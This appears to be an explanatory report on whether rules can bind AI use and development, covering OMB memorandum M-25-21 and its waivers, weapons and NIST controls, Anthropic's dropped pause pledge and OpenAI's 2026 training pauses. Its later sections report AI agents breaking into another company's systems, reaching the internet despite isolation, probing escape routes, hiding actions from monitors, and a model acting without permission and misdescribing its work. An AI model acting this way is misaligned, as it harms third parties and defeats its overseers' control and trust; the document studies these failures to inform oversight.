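*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets requirements for US federal agencies' use of AI. It is memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which Russell Vought heads. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to public services.

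An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before deploying it. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, when appropriate, give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these steps. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

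This consequence is firm, but it applies to the use of a system as a whole. Suppose an agency has tested and approved an agent that decides whether people still qualify for a benefit. If the agent wrongly cuts off someone's payments a month later, the agency has already met the requirement for prior testing, and that person depends on the review and appeal. The memorandum governs only the agencies' own conduct and, by its own terms, creates no rights for the public.

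Agencies also have three lawful ways around the minimum practices:

- *Classification.* The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as robots that could seriously injure people. An official can decide in writing that a particular use doesn't meet the definition, for instance because the AI's output isn't really a principal basis for the decision.
- *Pilots.* A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency still has to apply the practices where practicable, and let people opt out when possible.
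- *Waivers.* The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific system if meeting it would increase risks overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The waiver is an override in law, and parts of it are well designed. The agency's chief AI officer must give written reasons based on a risk assessment of the specific system, can't delegate the decision, and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency reports every waiver to OMB within 30 days and, as far as the law allows, publishes a summary. But Vought doesn't require a substitute protection while the waiver lasts, whereas chemical plants need one when they bypass a sensor. The officer must consult other officials but is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so may be the person who most wants the project to go ahead. And because an agency can waive a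 requirement that gets in the way of critical work, the requirement isn't strictly a mandatory condition.

In the memorandum, Vought asks for a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". Because waiting for approval can itself be dangerous, he doesn't expect a person to approve the activation of an AI-based safety device that has to act immediately to prevent an injury. The agency must still decide how to oversee the device.

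### Weapons and the reference monitor

M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems, and for autonomous weapons it refers agencies to Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version of that directive comes closer to governing single actions. A weapon must be designed to complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must either end the engagement (refusal, in the terms used for refunds) or get further input from its operator before continuing (escalation).

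Anderson's three demands from 1972 also appear in an official standard, the catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53) published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the catalogue's fifth revision, the reference monitor is control AC-25. NIST does not include AC-25 in any of its baselines, the standard selections of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organisation has to choose to add it.

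| Text | Action it governs | Condition beforehand | If the condition isn't met | Other routes to the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Sending an order to an exchange or alternative trading system | Yes, for every order | The broker's system rejects the order | Covered, with narrow exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 14, general duty | Operating a high-risk system | No, people must be able to intervene | A person can override or stop the system | Not addressed |
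| AI Act, Article 14, biometric matches | Acting on a match | Yes, two people confirm it | No action or decision based on the match | Measures must ensure the result, but can be procedures |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Operating a high-risk system | No | A fail-safe plan is one option | Protection against outside tampering |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Using a high-risk system | For public authorities, registration | No use; also suspension if a risk appears later, and an immediate stop if a biometric authorisation is rejected | Not addressed |
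| OMB M-25-21 | An agency's use of high-impact AI | Yes, once before deployment | The agency discontinues the use | Pilots, waivers and reclassification are lawful ways out |
| Directive 3000.09 | An engagement by an autonomous weapon | Limits of time and area | The weapon ends the engagement or asks its operator | Not addressed |
| NIST AC-25 | Any access under the chosen policy | Yes, for every access | Depends on the policy | Covered, if the organisation adopts the control |

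Only Rule 15c3-5 imposes a binding duty to make a check unavoidable for a whole class of actions. AC-25 is stricter because it also requires a mechanism that people can analyse completely, but it binds only organisations that adopt it by choice or because another rule requires it. The two-person confirmation is meant to do something similar for a single kind of decision. A company could comply with everything else in the table and still have an unguarded voucher tool.

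Exchanges already accepted orders only from their members, so the SEC could attach the duty to a point that every exchange order had to pass through, and then extend it to alternative trading systems. Lawmakers can't do the same for AI agents, because their actions don't pass through a common point. A refund goes through a bank, an email through a mail server, and a deletion through whatever system stores the file. A comparable law for agents would probably have to name the effects it covers and put the duty on whoever runs the last system before each one. For refunds, that would be the operator of the company's payment system or its bank, and for vouchers, the shop that accepts them.

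## Company rules that are meant to stop training or release

AI agents' actions have no common point where a law could place a check, but a law could place one at the company that trains the models behind them, because the company controls the computers, the files that hold the finished model, and access to it. Several AI companies have written rules that commit them to stop training or hold back a release if a model becomes too dangerous for their safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three early policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reported that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment, and that all three may change over time.

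These rules control whether a company trains a model, uses it internally, or releases it. The check is a threshold, usually a level of dangerous ability that tests can detect, plus a decision by named people on whether the safeguards are adequate. Alternate paths include letting employees use a model that the public can't, having a partner release it, and giving access to a few selected customers. The company can also rewrite the rule, whereas the refund agent can't change its 500-euro limit if that limit is stored out of its reach.

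Internal use is easy to overlook because it involves no public launch. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and EU law. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal use only "in some cases". Yet the incidents that preceded OpenAI's pauses in 2026 happened during testing and training.

### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that certain capability levels triggered a review before a model was first released or used in another product. It said the companies had applied this process to several models, including GPT-4.

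A *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them and without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Their account is compatible with Microsoft's statement, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its public launch in 2023 without having approved the earlier test.

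If the account is right, the board had a rule and a procedure, but Microsoft could run the model in Bing without the board's approval because it had its own access to the model. OpenAI could have made that approval unavoidable only by withholding the model from Microsoft until the board approved.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said that in such a case the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful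 models".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. It instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

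Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons. The company argued that one developer's pause does little good if the others carry on. OpenAI's framework makes a similar allowance. AI News quotes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would first need rigorous confirmation.

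The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some went further and argued that no AI company's safety commitments still deserve trust. If Anthropic couldn't keep such a promise, other companies have little reason to make one.

Anthropic's decision has some merit, because a pledge that a company doesn't intend to keep gives false assurance, and outsiders can plan better around an honest statement. But the old pledge was meant for situations in which a pause would be expensive, and Anthropic removed it because pausing had become too expensive, so it was not a mandatory condition. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. A company could make such a rule harder to rewrite by letting any weakening take effect only after six months, or only with the consent of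 an outside body.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's main rule is its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had therefore failed to meet two conditions. Its containment and monitoring were not good enough for the models it was already training, and it could no longer show that Astra was below the Critical level.

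OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for good results. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. A significant number of other Astra workloads also had to wait until they met new security requirements.

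During OpenAI's pause, smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did work on Astra that already met the requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* therefore described the pause as narrower than the word "pause" implies. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

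OpenAI's posts don't name the people who made the decision. The company told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided whether it had met them, and it was also rewriting the framework at the time. The changes it announced made the rules stricter, but it could have loosened them under the same arrangement.

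OpenAI handled the uncertainty well by restricting work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof that the model had reached it. This is like blocking a refund when the identity service returns no clear answer. But the check came late, because tests can detect an ability only after training has created it. Testing intermediate versions can reveal the ability sooner, but it can't establish in advance what a training run will produce.

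### Releasing a model at the Critical level

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal.

The framework still allowed the release, because it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and OpenAI judged that Astra's did. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra that month, but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In the terms used for refunds, OpenAI constrained the release rather than refusing it. The restricted access is also an authorised exception, because the testers get abilities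 that OpenAI considers too risky for everyone else. Its safety depends on how carefully OpenAI chooses the testers and monitors what they do.

OpenAI supported its judgement with several tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's refusals, so OpenAI also uses separate software to detect misuse. In another test, the researchers gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Astra never tried this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried it in 56% of runs.

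The UK AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, got a less reassuring result. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests differ, so both results can be correct. But "sufficiently" is as hard to test as "appropriate", and a company that picks its own tests can get a more favourable result than an outsider would.

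### The second pause

On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant network isolation to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then decided, again on its own, to pause training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. The pause didn't extend to less capable models or to work without tools.

Under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious monitoring alerts is a false alarm. On 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. A person had started reviewing the alert within three minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.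 If the alert belonged to the most serious class, staff took much longer than the rule allowed. The rule also in effect fails open, because a run continues until somebody pauses it.

OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It works in the shared system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team's own code. This shortens the delay after an order, but people may still take hours to give one.

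Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that monitors would notice.

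METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, which did not require their agreement. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

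### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done. Mint reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI scrapped the October release but planned to keep training the same underlying model for later versions, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In mid-November, the company still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back.

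This case is better evidence that OpenAI acts on its test results than that it follows a rule against its own interest. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier. Chief executive Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and that failed only because it put other people at risk.

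### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, while the second pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a company should have to provide structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

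The proposal improves on the earlier rules by requiring a positive case for continuing a run, so missing evidence would block it. Several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Thezvi would add the board and technical staff, since everyone with a veto in the proposal belongs to senior management. These managers are also less independent than their number suggests, because they all depend on the same company for their pay.

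Runs would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This rule wouldn't have stopped the run on 20 September, because a person began reviewing the alert within minutes. It would be safer to make the automatic pause depend on whether someone has ruled out a real breach.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, fills part of that gap. It describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it is released to the public, so internal deployment no longer goes unchecked, at least on paper.

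### Whether a pause hands the lead to others

On 30 November, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic announced that it had chosen to delay the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the extra time would go into security and alignment and that no specific incident had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. According to a post on an aggregator site, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

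Amodei still rejects a general halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company with a three-month lead that stopped completely would lose about an eighth of that lead in 11 days, nearly half in six weeks, and all of it in a pause with no end date. The argument against one company pausing alone is weak for short pauses but much stronger for Anthropic's 2023 pledge, under which a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. The actual losses are probably smaller, because other work continued during each pause.

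The argument also assumes that rivals carry on and are less careful. Google did carry on, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Whether that made the world less safe depends on Google's safeguards, which a competitor cannot easily judge. Companies also have an interest in believing that their own lead is good for everyone.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't treat a six-week delay as a commercial disaster. This is weak evidence, because it covers a single day's trading less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

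Rivals could avoid most of the disadvantage by pausing under the same conditions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something like this within hours of Amodei's essay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. A shared threshold would need a measurement that rivals trust, and the proposal doesn't settle how the threshold would be enforced.

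### What could bind a company against its own interest

Several companies already give board committees a role. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists escalation to the board and a separate trust at Anthropic, internal councils at Google DeepMind, and a safety advisory group at OpenAI that reports to management and a board committee. A committee can bind managers if a training run or release can't go ahead without its approval. OpenAI commits to less in its November post, which says that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Even a committee with a veto is part of the company, so it restrains managers better than it restrains the company as a whole.

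Embedded outside evaluators could see more than a committee that relies on management's reports. Amodei proposes giving them "employee-like access" so that they can assess a company's safety practices independently. The pilot review at OpenAI suggests that this can work, because METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the company's internal systems. METR has also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, at Anthropic's invitation. But evaluators who can only report what they find cannot stop a company from going ahead. A company could require their written confirmation before resuming a run, though it could also drop that requirement unless a law or contract prevented it from doing so.

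If the same evaluators worked inside every leading company, their information would help companies make conditional promises, because each could learn whether the others were keeping to an agreement. OpenAI complains that it had to choose whether to pause without knowing if other laboratories applied comparable standards. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, and that body could in principle write the common rules.

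Public promises have so far been stronger than the means of enforcing them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that refuses an audit may still look worse because of the accord, but an auditor can't stop a training run unless someone gives it that authority.

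A contract is enforceable only if the other party wants to enforce it. For example, a company's cloud provider could agree to withhold computing power for a large training run until an independent evaluator confirmed that the safeguards were in place. This would put the check outside the company and tie it to something every large training run needs. But the provider earns money from training, so it might prefer to renegotiate. The contract would bind the company more firmly if a third party, such as an insurer or a public body, could also enforce it.

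A law would be harder to rewrite than a company's own rules, and it would also apply to the company's rivals. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. A waiting period is easier to check than a requirement for "adequate safeguards", but an inspector would still need the company's records, because outsiders can't observe how it uses a model internally.

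Critics object that such laws could protect established companies from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, adds that Amodei says little about how to keep the regulator in check. That objection is strong if one official can halt a company at will, but weaker if the law sets the conditions in advance and a court can review each decision.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. On 20 September, OpenAI was already able to stop its run, but the run continued for more than two hours after the alert. A law of this kind would therefore also have to specify when a company must use the switch.
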